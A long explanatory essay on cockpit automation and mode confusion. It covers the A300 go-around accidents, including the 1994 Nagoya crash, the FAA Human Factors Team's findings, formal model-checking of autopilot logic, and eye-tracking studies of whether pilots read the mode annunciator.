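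In January 1989, a captain approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around lever on an older A300, then pushed the column forward to counter the resulting climb. The nose rose above 35 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before he recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand. In January 1991, Airbus added a caution to the A300-600 manual, explaining that the autopilot would move the stabiliser against a pilot who pushed on the column and warning that "a risk of out of trim is real" in land and go-around modes.

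The following month, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow on autopilot when a controller told the crew to go around. The pilot thought the nose was too high and pushed it down. In go-around mode this did not disconnect the autopilot, which offset his push by moving the stabiliser to its nose-up limit. As the aircraft climbed through 1,500 feet, the autopilot changed to altitude capture mode. The pilot's push now disconnected it, leaving the stabiliser at that limit. The nose rose to about 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dived and climbed again four times, reaching 11,755 feet at its highest. The crew believed throughout that the autopilot was still on. They recovered after reducing thrust and unintentionally trimming the nose down. None of the 109 people on board was hurt.

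Airbus issued a service bulletin in June 1993 for a software change that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing firmly on the controls. It classed the change as "recommended" rather than "mandatory". China Airlines received the bulletin in July, judged it not urgent, and decided to modify its flight control computers when they next needed repair. None of the computers needed repair before the accident.

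### Nagoya, 1994

On the evening of 26 April 1994, a China Airlines A300-600R was approaching Nagoya, Japan, in good weather, with the first officer flying by hand. About 100 seconds before the crash, he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits below the thrust lever knob. The table gives the sequence of events from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), with some timings calculated from a letter by the US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB (1994).

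| Time after lever | Altitude | Event | Stabiliser (nose-up) | Elevator (nose-down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,070 ft | Go-around mode engages and thrust rises | 5.3° | 0–1° |
| 13 s | 1,040 ft | Both autopilots engage, in go-around mode | 5.3° | 3.5° |
| About 32 s | 880 ft | Stabiliser reaches its nose-up limit | 12.3° | 8.5° |
| 44 s | 700 ft | First officer disconnects the autopilots | 12.3° | Still nose-down |
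| 52 s | 570 ft | Stall protection adds thrust | 12.3° | 9.9° |
| 58 s | About 500 ft | Captain takes control and pushes fully forward | 12.3° | Near its limit |
| 66 s | 600 ft | Captain adds thrust to go around | 12.3° | At its limit |

The first officer's push initially worked. The aircraft levelled off, then descended toward the glideslope, while the autopilot tilted the stabiliser the other way. Disconnecting the autopilots stopped the stabiliser but did not return it to its earlier position. The first officer told the captain that he still could not push the nose down.

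Alpha floor, a protection function that adds thrust automatically when the wing is close to stalling, then activated. The A300's engines hang below the wings, so the added thrust also raised the nose, and the elevator had almost no movement left to oppose it. The captain reduced the thrust, then increased it again to abandon the landing. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled, fell from 1,730 feet and crashed beside the runway. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

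The annunciator showed GO AROUND, and the captain read it. Five seconds after the lever moved, he pointed out to the first officer that he had triggered it, and he later reminded him twice that the aircraft was in go-around mode. These remarks, captured on the cockpit recording, contradict David Learmount's statement in Flight International in 1996 that the crew did not realise the mode was active. The crew instead had trouble leaving the mode and knowing what it did to the stabiliser.

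To leave go-around mode, a pilot had to select both another vertical mode and another lateral mode. Pressing the LAND button alone had no effect, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission inferred that the crew had done this. The manual did not fully explain the procedure. If a pilot selected only vertical speed, for example, GO AROUND would disappear from the annunciator although the mode had not completely disengaged, which would have misled even a pilot who read the display carefully.

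The stabiliser's position was harder to follow than the mode. It appeared on indicators and trim wheels on the pedestal between the pilots, outside their normal view and hard to read in a dark cockpit. A "whooler" sounded when a pilot trimmed with the switches on the control wheel, but not when the autopilot trimmed. Airbus had originally designed it to sound in both cases, but British certification officials asked for less of it during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was in command mode. The cockpit recorder picked up the trim switch being used three times while the autopilots were on, when it had no effect.

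The investigators established that the first officer had triggered the lever, that both autopilots had engaged in go-around mode, and that the stabiliser had moved as designed. They could not determine why he had triggered the lever or which pilot had engaged the autopilots. The crew probably engaged them hoping that land mode would bring the aircraft back to the glideslope. The commission did not decide whether the captain was unaware that the autopilots were on, thought that the first officer had already left go-around mode, or believed from his experience on the Boeing 747 that a pilot could safely override the autopilot.

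The commission listed 12 factors that together caused the accident, including the position of the lever, the missing warning, the unclear manual, the captain's late takeover, poor coordination between the pilots, and the modification that China Airlines had not yet made. It concluded that this modification would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the extreme stabiliser position. The NTSB had already written in August 1994 that a disconnect or an alert would probably have prevented the accident. It found that Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected in several ways when a pilot opposed them, and that the lack of a warning for a moving stabiliser appeared to be unique to the A300 and A310.

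In August 1994 the French authorities ordered airlines to modify the computers within 24 months, and in November the FAA gave US operators 60 days. Airbus reclassified its bulletin as mandatory in December. The modification did not work below 400 feet, so the NTSB asked the FAA to require a disconnect at any altitude and in any mode, along with an alert whenever the stabiliser moved.

### Toulouse, 1994

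On 30 June 1994, two months after Nagoya, an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. The captain was Airbus's chief test pilot, and the co-pilot was a training captain from Air Inter. They were testing how the autopilot handled an engine failure just after takeoff. The co-pilot flew the takeoff while the captain engaged the autopilot, throttled back the left engine and switched off a hydraulic circuit.

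The autopilot was still set to a target altitude of 2,000 feet from an earlier test. Altitude capture begins earlier in a steep climb, so it began almost as soon as the autopilot engaged. Capture mode had no limit on how far it could raise the nose. After the captain reduced the left engine's thrust, the autopilot kept following a path the aircraft could no longer sustain, and the speed fell to 100 knots. The crew needed at least 118 knots to keep control with such uneven thrust. They reduced power on the other engine to stop the roll, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

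The mode label disappears from the main flight display when the nose is extremely high, so the pilots could not see it at the critical moment. They appear to have expected the autopilot to manage the climb safely, though exactly what they believed about the mode is uncertain. The French inquiry found that several causes combined and that none would have been enough alone. It cited the missing pitch protection, the hidden label, the captain's fatigue after a long day and his slow reaction, an incomplete briefing, unclear division of tasks and a very steep takeoff.

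### Crew discipline and training

Some of the same evidence supports the simpler explanation that these crews flew badly or had not learned their aircraft. The Bangalore inquiry mainly blamed the pilots for not adding thrust in time even though they knew the mode. At Strasbourg the captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320, and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists 61 for the co-pilot. Whatever caused the steep descent, neither pilot noticed it in time, although their displays showed the altitude and rate of descent. The German investigators of the Moscow incident faulted the crew's coordination as well as their understanding of the autopilot.

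The case for crew error is strong at Nagoya too. The captain read checklists to himself when he should have completed them with the first officer. He did not call out that the aircraft had strayed from the glideslope. He ordered "disengage it" without saying what to disengage, and the first officer did not tell him how heavy the controls had become until late in the approach. The pilots could have disconnected the autopilots early and flown the go-around by hand, and the manual included an instruction not to fight the autopilot.

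But discipline could not have made up for the gaps in the pilots' training. China Airlines had no A300-600R simulator of its own. The captain trained in Thailand from an outdated checklist that omitted the misuse of the autopilot in a go-around, and French and Taiwanese officials said the simulator there did not reproduce its effect. The first officer's instructor in France had marked the exercise as completed, but the investigators could not find out how he had been taught it. The airline had used a report on the Moscow incident in its training, but neither pilot was assigned to the A300-600R at the time.

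Training alone also does not explain why the conflict recurred. Crews at different airlines pushed against the autopilot in 1985, 1989, 1991 and 1994, and two of those cases began when someone accidentally touched the same lever. The earlier crews survived, so skill, altitude and luck all mattered. A better-trained crew might well have survived Nagoya, but the software change would have protected a badly trained crew too, without relying on anyone to remember a caution under stress. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission said that routine training could prepare crews for such situations only to a limited extent, and asked France and Airbus to review the design in light of how people think in an emergency.

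The Toulouse crew are further evidence that inexperience does not explain every case, although fatigue and haste weaken the example. Rosenkrans also mentions a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers introduced vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path, even though the annunciator had shown each change normally.

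Strasbourg fits the design explanation less well. The controls made it easy to confuse angle with vertical speed, but nobody proved that the confusion occurred. The aircraft also lacked a ground proximity warning system. FlightGlobal reports that the French authorities did not then require one, and that Air Inter had decided against it because of frequent false alarms. A court later acquitted Airbus's former chief engineer, Bernard Ziegler, of charges over the aircraft's design. The verdict did not establish what the captain had believed about the mode.

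### The FAA's Human Factors Team

The Nagoya accident prompted the FAA to set up a Human Factors Team in 1994, with members from the FAA, NASA, the European Joint Aviation Authorities and universities. The FAA asked the team to look beyond the label of "flight crew error" and examine design, training, airline operations and regulation. The team published *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* in June 1996.

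The team studied 24 accidents and serious incidents and drew heavily on pilots' reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to Learmount, 13 of the 24 cases involved Airbus aircraft, six involved Boeing aircraft and three involved McDonnell Douglas aircraft. These numbers cannot show which manufacturer's aircraft were safer, because the team chose cases that involved automation and did not compare them with the number of flights. Voluntary reports, like the earlier surveys, also cannot show how common a problem is.

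Mode confusion was the team's main example of a weakness that could lead to an accident. It was also the most common problem in the Airbus cases, where crews usually confused vertical speed with flight path angle. The Boeing cases were more varied. As Sarter and Woods had found, crews tended to notice trouble from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. The team suspected that the displays did not help pilots catch errors in time. The aircraft's behaviour could also be too subtle to notice. In 1991 the autopilot of an Evergreen Boeing 747 let the aircraft roll slowly at night, and the crew did not realise until the bank had passed 90 degrees.

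Several factors in the Nagoya accident recurred in other cases. Systems behaved differently from one mode to another, and pilots knew too little about what the modes did. Confused crews engaged the autopilot to get back to the intended path, or were reluctant to turn it off. Manufacturers and certifiers had also made wrong assumptions about crews. The European certifiers had wanted an automatic go-around to continue unless the pilot deliberately disconnected the autopilot, because a crew might need to go around late in a landing with almost no visibility. They had not expected a crew to keep pushing against the autopilot.

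The crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 involved another kind of breakdown. A pilot entered what he thought was the identifier of a beacon on the approach, but in the FMS it belonged to a different beacon, far off the aircraft's heading. The autopilot turned toward that beacon in lateral navigation mode, and the crew let the turn continue while descending among mountains. Because the FMS and the charts used different naming conventions, the crew could have read the mode correctly and still misunderstood where the aircraft was going.

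The team wanted equipment that tolerated human error, and it asked regulators, manufacturers and airlines to change their practices together. It recommended that the FAA review existing autopilots for hazardous speeds, attitudes and manoeuvres. It also recommended that airlines' manuals and training explain when an autopilot or autothrottle would engage, disengage or change mode, and when pilots should use it. Kathy Abbott of NASA, who co-chaired the team, said that pilots mostly learned the automation on the job and took about a year of airline flying to become competent.

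The team warned that economic pressure discouraged safety changes unless they were strongly linked to an accident. The A300 modification had been recommended for ten months before the Nagoya accident but became compulsory only afterwards. In March 1996 the European authorities dropped the requirement that the autopilot stay engaged when a pilot pushed on the column in go-around mode. The FAA's general 1964 rule on autopilots stayed in force until 2006.

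## Autopilot logic and pilots' understanding as state machines, 1993 to 2003

Airbus learned of the conflict between pilot and autopilot on the A300 when crews encountered it in flight. During the 1990s, computer scientists and psychologists looked for ways to find such problems before crews did. Autopilot logic is deterministic and written down, so a computer can check every case against what the pilot expects, provided someone writes down those expectations too. Several researchers tested their methods on the same event, a climb in a flight simulator.

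### The MD-88 climb

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and the related MD-88, and the researchers observed five altitude deviations. Everett Palmer of NASA's Ames Research Center described one of them in 1995. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the California research institute SRI International, analysed it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002).

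The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, and selected vertical speed mode with a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he pressed the button for indicated airspeed mode, in which the aircraft climbs at whatever rate keeps it at the selected speed. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to change to altitude capture mode. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute.

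Turning the wheel took the autopilot out of altitude capture and back into vertical speed mode, with no capture armed. A moment earlier, the same turn would only have changed how the aircraft climbed to 5,000 feet. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

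The captain's explanation was wrong. Capture had armed, but the autopilot then disarmed it, as it always did on entering altitude capture mode. The annunciator correctly removed "ALT" from the armed-mode window and showed "ALT CAP" in the pitch-mode window. But nobody can read and interpret two changed labels in a tenth of a second, and the captain had presumably started to reach for the wheel before they changed. For the rest of the climb, the empty window where "ALT" had been was the clue that the aircraft would not stop at 5,000 feet.

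### Comparing the autopilot with the pilot's model

A state machine lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, proposed writing both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model in this form and comparing them. They used a generic mental model rather than the beliefs of a particular pilot. Analysts can derive such a model from training material or from a simple expectation, such as that pressing a button twice will turn a function on and then off.

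They thought an MD-88 pilot might plausibly believe that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, while capture determines whether the climb will end. The pilot might also believe that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot turns capture off. The table compares these beliefs with the autopilot's behavior in Rushby's version of the analysis.

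| Event | Pilot's mental model | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture turns on or off | Capture arms or disarms |
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | Pitch mode changes, and capture stays as it was | Pitch mode changes, which ends altitude capture mode if it was active |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Nothing changes | If capture is armed, it disarms and altitude capture mode begins |
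| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Capture turns off | If capture is armed or altitude capture mode is active, altitude hold begins |

The mental model omits the altitude capture mode, which a pilot might know about but regard as a detail of how the aircraft levels off. The omission matters only if some sequence of events leads the autopilot to do something the pilot does not expect.

To look for such a sequence, Rushby had to define agreement. Let *B* mean that the pilot believes a capture is on, *A* that capture is armed, and *C* that altitude capture mode is active. The mental model and the autopilot agree when

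*B* = (*A* or *C*)

The pilot should therefore expect the aircraft to level off at the selected altitude if, and only if, the autopilot is waiting to capture that altitude or is already capturing it.

Rushby then used model checking, which automatically searches all reachable states of a finite model for any that violate a stated property. He used Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a program from Stanford University. It tries every possible event from the starting state, then every event from each resulting state, until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. The model contains no altitudes or speeds, only events such as "near" and "arrived", which can happen in any order. Some orders are physically impossible, so the search can report false violations, and the analyst then has to add detail to the model to rule them out. But if the property holds for every sequence the model allows, it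 also holds for the physically possible ones.

The search found this path:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed (*A*) | Pilot believes capture is on (*B*) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

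This is essentially what happened in the simulator. Murφ found it in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. Test pilots in a simulator behave more like airline pilots than a model that represents only one belief does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby therefore recommended adding model checking to experiments with people rather than replacing them.

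Rushby's method found a problem that was already known, which is weak evidence that it would have found the problem beforehand. He knew what had happened to the MD-88 crew when he chose the mental model, and an analyst without that knowledge might have chosen one that did not expose the problem. He also wrote that he had no idea whether his specification matched the real autopilot. The method gave more impressive results when he used it on a proposed repair.

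### Testing a repair

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, had analysed the MD-88 case with Palmer in 1997. They wrote a formal specification of the relevant logic, examined it by hand and found the confusing interaction between the pitch mode and capture. They suggested leaving capture armed until the aircraft entered altitude hold. If a pilot then changed the pitch mode during the level-off, capture would still be armed to end the climb.

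Rushby put this change into his model and ran the search again. The change removed the original problem but created another. If a pilot armed a capture and then pressed altitude hold to level off early, the repaired model would disarm the capture, which the original had left armed, while the pilot still believed it was armed. If the pilot then resumed the climb, the aircraft would again have no altitude at which to stop. Rushby found the same effect in Leveson and Palmer's own specification. They had warned that their repair might interfere with other design goals but had not reported this consequence.

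Rushby next changed the model so that altitude hold would suspend a capture without disarming it. The search then found that pressing the capture button a second time during the level-off would disarm capture, but the aircraft would stay in altitude capture mode and level off anyway. He fixed this by making the button inactive in that mode. The search now covered all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

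This success depended partly on a change to the model of the pilot. Rushby blocked the button press in the model, so pressing the button changed neither the autopilot nor the pilot's belief. A real pilot could still press the button and think that the capture was off. The final result therefore applies to pilots who know that the button does nothing during a level-off, an exception missing from the original mental model.

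Even so, the search found consequences of a tiny piece of logic that two experts had not reported. None of Rushby's versions had more than 14 reachable states, while engineers who check computer hardware routinely search tens of millions. Each change took only minutes, so it was also easy to try alternatives.

Rushby also used his method to study forgetfulness. He added an event called "whoops", which could reverse the pilot's belief about capture at any time, and the search found numerous disagreements between that belief and the autopilot's actual state. He then added a light that showed whether capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light, no action left the pilot with a false belief about capture, but this result depended on the simulated pilot never failing to look at the light. Rushby acknowledged that his method did not cover excessive demands on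 a pilot's attention or difficulty in recalling the right mental model.

### Design features that invite confusion

Leveson and other colleagues also published an approach that needs no model of the pilot. They listed features of automation that had led to mode confusion, so that analysts could look for them in new designs. Steven Miller and James Potts of the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, working with NASA, applied some of these ideas to a flight guidance system in *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (1999). A flight guidance system keeps track of the modes and calculates steering commands for the autopilot and flight director.

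Their system was hypothetical, though its designers had studied several real ones. It was meant for a business jet or commuter aircraft and left out equipment failures and the more complicated VNAV modes. Miller and Potts matched parts of it to four of Leveson's six classes. For the other two, the table adds an inhibited button from the same specification and the MD-88 case.

| Leveson's class | Example |
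|---|---|
| Interface interpretation errors | Turning one wheel adjusts the target in pitch or vertical speed mode, but changes the mode in altitude hold |
| Inconsistent behaviour | An armed lateral approach mode is already steering the aircraft, but an armed vertical approach mode is not |
| Indirect mode changes | The flight director turns on by itself if the aircraft exceeds its speed limit |
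| Operator authority limits | The vertical speed button does not work while vertical approach mode is tracking the glideslope |
| Unintended side effects | On the MD-88, a new climb rate cancels the capture |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The main display looks the same whether navigation mode or approach mode is armed, and only lights beside the buttons differ |

A pilot could change the active vertical mode while vertical approach mode was armed and leave the approach armed, but trying to change the active lateral mode while lateral approach mode was armed would cancel the approach. Reviewers had missed this difference in several inspections of the written specification. It became obvious when Miller and Potts drew the modes side by side and stepped through an approach.

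They also searched for problems with a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct and check mathematical proofs. They first tried to prove a statement they knew to be false, that every crew action causes a mode change. The cases the program could not prove gave them a list of seven crew inputs that the system "ignored". They then tried to prove that the mode never changes without a crew input, and found three indirect mode changes. Once they added the known exceptions to each statement, the proofs succeeded. They could then repeat the proofs after every revision to check that nobody had introduced another exception.

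These lists were complete for the model but not necessarily useful. Miller and Potts counted an input as ignored if no mode changed, so the list of ignored inputs included turning the wheel in pitch mode, even though this sets a new pitch angle, as the pilot intends. One of the three indirect changes was an internal step that a crew could hardly detect, and Miller and Potts doubted that it should count as a mode change. A proof about a model applies to an aircraft only as far as the two match, and their formal model had a known error. Turning the wheel in vertical speed mode changed the mode when it should have changed only the target. They had written this model by hand, separately from the one that drove their simulated displays.

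Some confusing features existed for good reasons. With the autopilot off and the speed normal, the flight director button removed both the steering commands and the mode labels. With the autopilot on, the button removed only the commands, because regulations require the labels whenever the autopilot is on. To make the button consistent, a designer would have to break that rule or find another way to clear the display. Miller and Potts thought that pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists should judge each case together.

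They had planned to use diagrams from their executable specification for those discussions, but these contained too much design detail to explain the system to pilots. They instead drew a simpler version that showed only the modes and the main connections between them. Everything in it was true of the full version, but it lacked the detail needed to build the system. The drawings prompted lively debate among the specialists. Pilots who saw them were noncommittal about their value for training, possibly because they did not fly that aircraft.

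### Whether the pilot has enough information

Rushby suggested that analysts could also write an instruction manual as a state machine and compare it with the real system. Degani and Heymann were already comparing a model of the autopilot in the climb from 5,000 to 9,000 feet with a model of what its users could learn from the manual and the display. They wanted to find out whether those users could predict the next mode.

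A design fails this test if, for example, two internal states of the autopilot look the same on the display, the manual does not distinguish between them, and the same action leads to a different mode from each. No pilot can then reliably predict the result of that action.

In this climb, the missing information was the altitude at which capture had begun. When capture began at 7,000 feet, a pilot who dialled in 8,000 while passing 8,500 got the expected descent. If a gentler climb had delayed capture until 8,200 feet, the same setting would have cancelled it and the aircraft would have kept climbing. The display would have read "Capture" in both cases.

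This result does not depend on a guess about what pilots believe. Even a pilot with perfect memory and attention could not predict what the aircraft would do, so carelessness and inexperience cannot explain the failure. The designers could display the missing altitude and explain the rule, or they could remove the rule so that the autopilot treats every new altitude the same way.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A manufacturer could pass by printing all the rules and displaying every value they use, and still give pilots more information than they could apply in time. Whether pilots can use the information depends on how complicated the rules are, which other researchers tried to measure.

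### Measuring the complexity of mode changes

In *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft* (2000), Sanjay Vakil and John Hansman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology traced how the modes had accumulated over four generations of Boeing aircraft. The 727 of 1964 could hold an altitude and follow a glideslope, but had no autothrottle. The 747 added altitude capture and an autothrottle speed mode. By 1983 the 757 also had VNAV, flight level change, several thrust modes and automatic protection against stalling and overspeed. Manufacturers added a mode when the existing ones could not produce some new behaviour, and kept most of the old ones.

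Vakil and Hansman concluded that this process had apparently left autoflight systems without "a consistent global representation". They could find no single model that explained how the whole system behaved. Each mode made sense as a way of controlling the aircraft, but the rules for moving between modes followed no common principle. One airline's manual, for example, described two ways to start an immediate climb, only one of which would disengage the mode for following the planned vertical path, and then listed exceptions. On the 737, altitude capture also depended on a timer hidden from the pilots.

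According to Miller and Potts, Tony Lambregts, an FAA specialist in automated controls, put some of the blame on manufacturers' earlier decision to develop the autopilot and autothrottle as separate systems. Manufacturers then needed extra modes to coordinate the two. Lambregts argued that a controller designed to handle pitch and thrust together would need far fewer modes.

To compare mode changes, Vakil and Hansman borrowed a measure from software engineering called cyclomatic complexity. It counts the independent paths through a program, or in this case through the conditions that decide whether one mode will change to another. An analyst draws each mode and condition as a point, with arrows for the possible steps between them, and calculates

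*v* = *e* − *n* + (*t* + 1)

Here *e* is the number of arrows, *n* the number of points, and *t* the number of possible end points. If one condition decides whether mode X changes to mode Y, the diagram has three points, three arrows and one end point, so *v* is 2. If two conditions must both be true, *v* is 3. If either is enough, *v* is 4, because there is another route to mode Y. The same mode with a different target counts as a separate end point, since the aircraft will do something different.

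On the MD-11, going from altitude capture to altitude hold scored 2, and from vertical speed to altitude capture scored 5. Going back from altitude capture to vertical speed scored 10, because it involved seven conditions, an alternative route and two possible targets. A pilot could therefore have to consider much more than the wheel to predict what turning it would do. The captain of the MD-88, an older relative of the MD-11, had unintentionally made the same kind of change.

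Vakil and Hansman then asked pilots, through a website, to name the mode changes they found most complicated. Ninety-three replied, most of them experienced airline pilots. The most frequent answer, given by 12 pilots, was the switch from flight level change to altitude capture. Seven named vertical speed to altitude capture, and six named the reverse. The 29 answers that Vakil and Hansman had enough documentation to score averaged 6.45, compared with 3.91 for 33 ordinary mode changes on the 737-300 and 757.

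The difference suggests that the measure reflects something pilots notice. It does not show that a high score causes errors, because respondents reported what they found complicated, not what had gone wrong. The respondents were volunteers, and they may have been more likely to name modes they used often. Vakil and Hansman calculated the scores from flight crew manuals, which leave out some of the conditions, so the real logic may be more complicated than the scores indicate. The measure also gives every condition the same weight, however often pilots encounter it.

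A system can follow exact rules and still be hard to learn, partly because a person has to remember each exception separately and recognise when it applies, whereas a computer can apply an exception as easily as a general rule. Vakil and Hansman pointed out that software has few of the physical limits that discourage engineers from making machines too complicated. The difficulty caused by an extra condition may become apparent only after pilots start using the aircraft. Vakil and Hansman proposed that designers first agree on a model that pilots could understand, then base both the software specification and the training on it.

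### How pilots lose the exceptions

Denis Javaux, a Belgian researcher, proposed a theory of which conditions pilots are likely to forget. As Vakil and Hansman summarise the theory, people simplify a system in two ways as they use it.

Javaux described how pilots' mental models lose detail through a process he called frequential simplification. Each time a pilot sees a mode change, the link between that change and its apparent cause grows stronger. Other conditions may also be necessary, but if they are nearly always met, the pilot has no occasion to notice them, and they gradually drop out of the mental model. When one of them is not met, the pilot expects the usual result and gets a different one.

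The VNAV descents that failed to start in Sarter and Woods's survey fit this description. On most flights the panel altitude and the stored cruise altitude would have been right, so a pilot could come to think that reaching the descent point was all that was needed to start the descent. The MD-88 case also fits, because a pilot can change the vertical speed at any point in a climb without affecting the capture, except during the short level-off, when pilots seldom have a reason to touch the wheel.

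In the other process, inferential simplification, pilots extend a rule too far. If a switch has the same effect in almost every mode, they will assume that it has that effect in all of them. In the flight guidance system that Miller and Potts modelled, the heading, navigation and vertical speed buttons each turned their mode on and off, but the go-around button only turned its mode on. To leave go-around, the pilot had to select another mode, engage the autopilot or press a different button. A pilot who had learned from the other buttons would probably press go-around again, and nothing would happen. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study had made a similar assumption about the approach button.

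Experience does not necessarily correct either kind of simplification. The simplified model gives the right answer on ordinary flights, so each one reinforces it. A pilot could therefore learn an exception in training, pass a test on it, and then forget it through normal flying. Vakil and Hansman were particularly worried about emergency modes, which pilots rarely use but may need to understand in detail at short notice.

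The examples above are consistent with Javaux's theory but do not prove it, because a pilot who never learned a condition will make the same mistake as one who has forgotten it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test the same pilots soon after training and again after months of airline flying.

Rushby still proposed a way to use Javaux's theory. Analysts would take the mental model that the training material was supposed to teach, remove the parts that the theory predicted pilots would lose, and check what remained against the autopilot. They would still be assuming what a pilot knew, but the gaps in that knowledge would come from a theory rather than from a particular incident. Any disagreement between the model and the autopilot would point to an exception that pilots were likely to forget. The airline could then have pilots practise the exception regularly, or the manufacturer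 could remove it from the design.

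## Eye-tracking studies of whether pilots read the mode annunciator, 2000 to 2007

In one of Rushby's computer searches, the simulated pilot looked at the capture light before every action. Real pilots may not, and flight recorders don't record where they look. Investigators have still often concluded that crews were not watching their instruments properly. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization reviewed 24 accidents in 1994 in which crews had flown controllable aircraft into the ground, and concluded that in half of them the crew "did not monitor properly."

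In a simulator, an eye tracker can supply the missing record of which instrument a pilot's eyes are pointed at and for how long, using cameras and software. In *What's it doing now?*, presented for Boeing at a London symposium, Mumaw (2000) asked whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan their instruments poorly or because they know too little about the system to expect what it will do. If pilots do not look, they could learn better habits, or manufacturers could make mode changes more conspicuous. Neither remedy would do much for a pilot who reads the label but does not know what it implies.

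### Twenty pilots on a flight to Los Angeles

Mumaw was already studying this question with NASA's Ames Research Center and with Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens, both then at the University of Illinois. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the results in 2007 as *Pilots' monitoring strategies and performance on automated flight decks*.

The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400. As Mumaw describes it, each flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that did not move. They used real airline checklists and procedures, but the second pilot was part of the experiment. Some of the difficulties were ordinary. A late change of runway deleted the takeoff speeds from the FMS and changed a restriction of exactly 9,000 feet to "at or above" 9,000. Later a controller steered the aircraft off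 its planned route, so the pilot had to re-engage both LNAV and VNAV. Near the end the glideslope signal disappeared, as it had in the 1994 simulator study.

The researchers also displayed a false label on the annunciator three times. They changed the vertical mode label once in the climb and once on the descent path, and the autothrottle label later in the descent. Each false label showed a mode that would not normally appear at that point in a flight, while the aircraft continued to fly as before.

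Another event produced a genuine label that required the pilots to act. VNAV has several submodes, each with its own label. In VNAV PTH, the aircraft follows the path the FMS has calculated and starts down at the planned point. In VNAV ALT, it holds the altitude on the mode control panel and will not start down unless the pilot takes an extra step. During the cruise, the pilots had to enter a new cruise altitude, which put the autopilot into VNAV ALT. The aircraft would fly level in either submode until the descent point, so until then the pilots could not tell from its behaviour that anything was wrong.

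The researchers recorded each pilot's gaze and actions. After the flight, they tested the pilot's mental model, including how each VNAV submode behaves. They treated the thrust, roll and pitch labels as separate areas so they could tell which part of the annunciator a pilot looked at. They planned to calculate averages for each phase of flight and examine where pilots looked just after each event.

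On average, the pilots looked at the main flight display 31 percent of the time and at the navigation display, which shows a map of the route, 25 percent of the time. On the main flight display, they looked mostly at airspeed, attitude, altitude and vertical speed. They looked at the annunciator 2.5 percent of the time. A glance at it lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on that display. If the 2.5 percent applies to the whole hour, they looked at the annunciator for about 90 seconds, or 225 glances, one every 16 seconds.

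Other studies Sarter reviews produced higher figures. Huettig and colleagues (1999) measured 4.7 percent for pilots flying an Airbus A340 simulator. Dill and Young (2015) found that at least one pilot in a crew was looking at the annunciator for about 12 percent of the flight. Their crews flew only approaches, some with bad weather, conflicting traffic or failed equipment, and so had more reason to check it.

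These averages don't show whether pilots looked at the mode annunciator often enough. A mode label takes a fraction of a second to read and may stay the same for many minutes, while airspeed and altitude change all the time. Even 2.5 percent could be enough if pilots looked at the right moments. The planted labels and the VNAV ALT event are therefore better evidence than the averages.

### Failing to look and failing to understand

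Sarter reports the results for the false labels. Mumaw and Billman report those for VNAV ALT in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. The table groups the 20 pilots by what they did in each case, with some numbers worked out by subtraction.

| Event | Noticed or corrected the mode | Looked at the label without reacting | Did not look at the label |
|---|---|---|---|
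| Each of the three false labels | 0 or 1 | 9 to 12 | 8 to 10 |
| VNAV ALT during the cruise | 4 | 9 | 7 |

The pilots had 60 chances in total to notice a false mode label. One pilot noticed one label, early in the descent. In both kinds of event, the pilot had looked at the label in about half of the failures.

The results from the false labels may exaggerate the problem. The labels had no effect on the aircraft, and the only sign that a pilot had noticed one was a remark, an expression of surprise or an action. Some pilots might have seen an odd label, checked that the aircraft was flying correctly, and said nothing. Others may have assumed the simulator was faulty.

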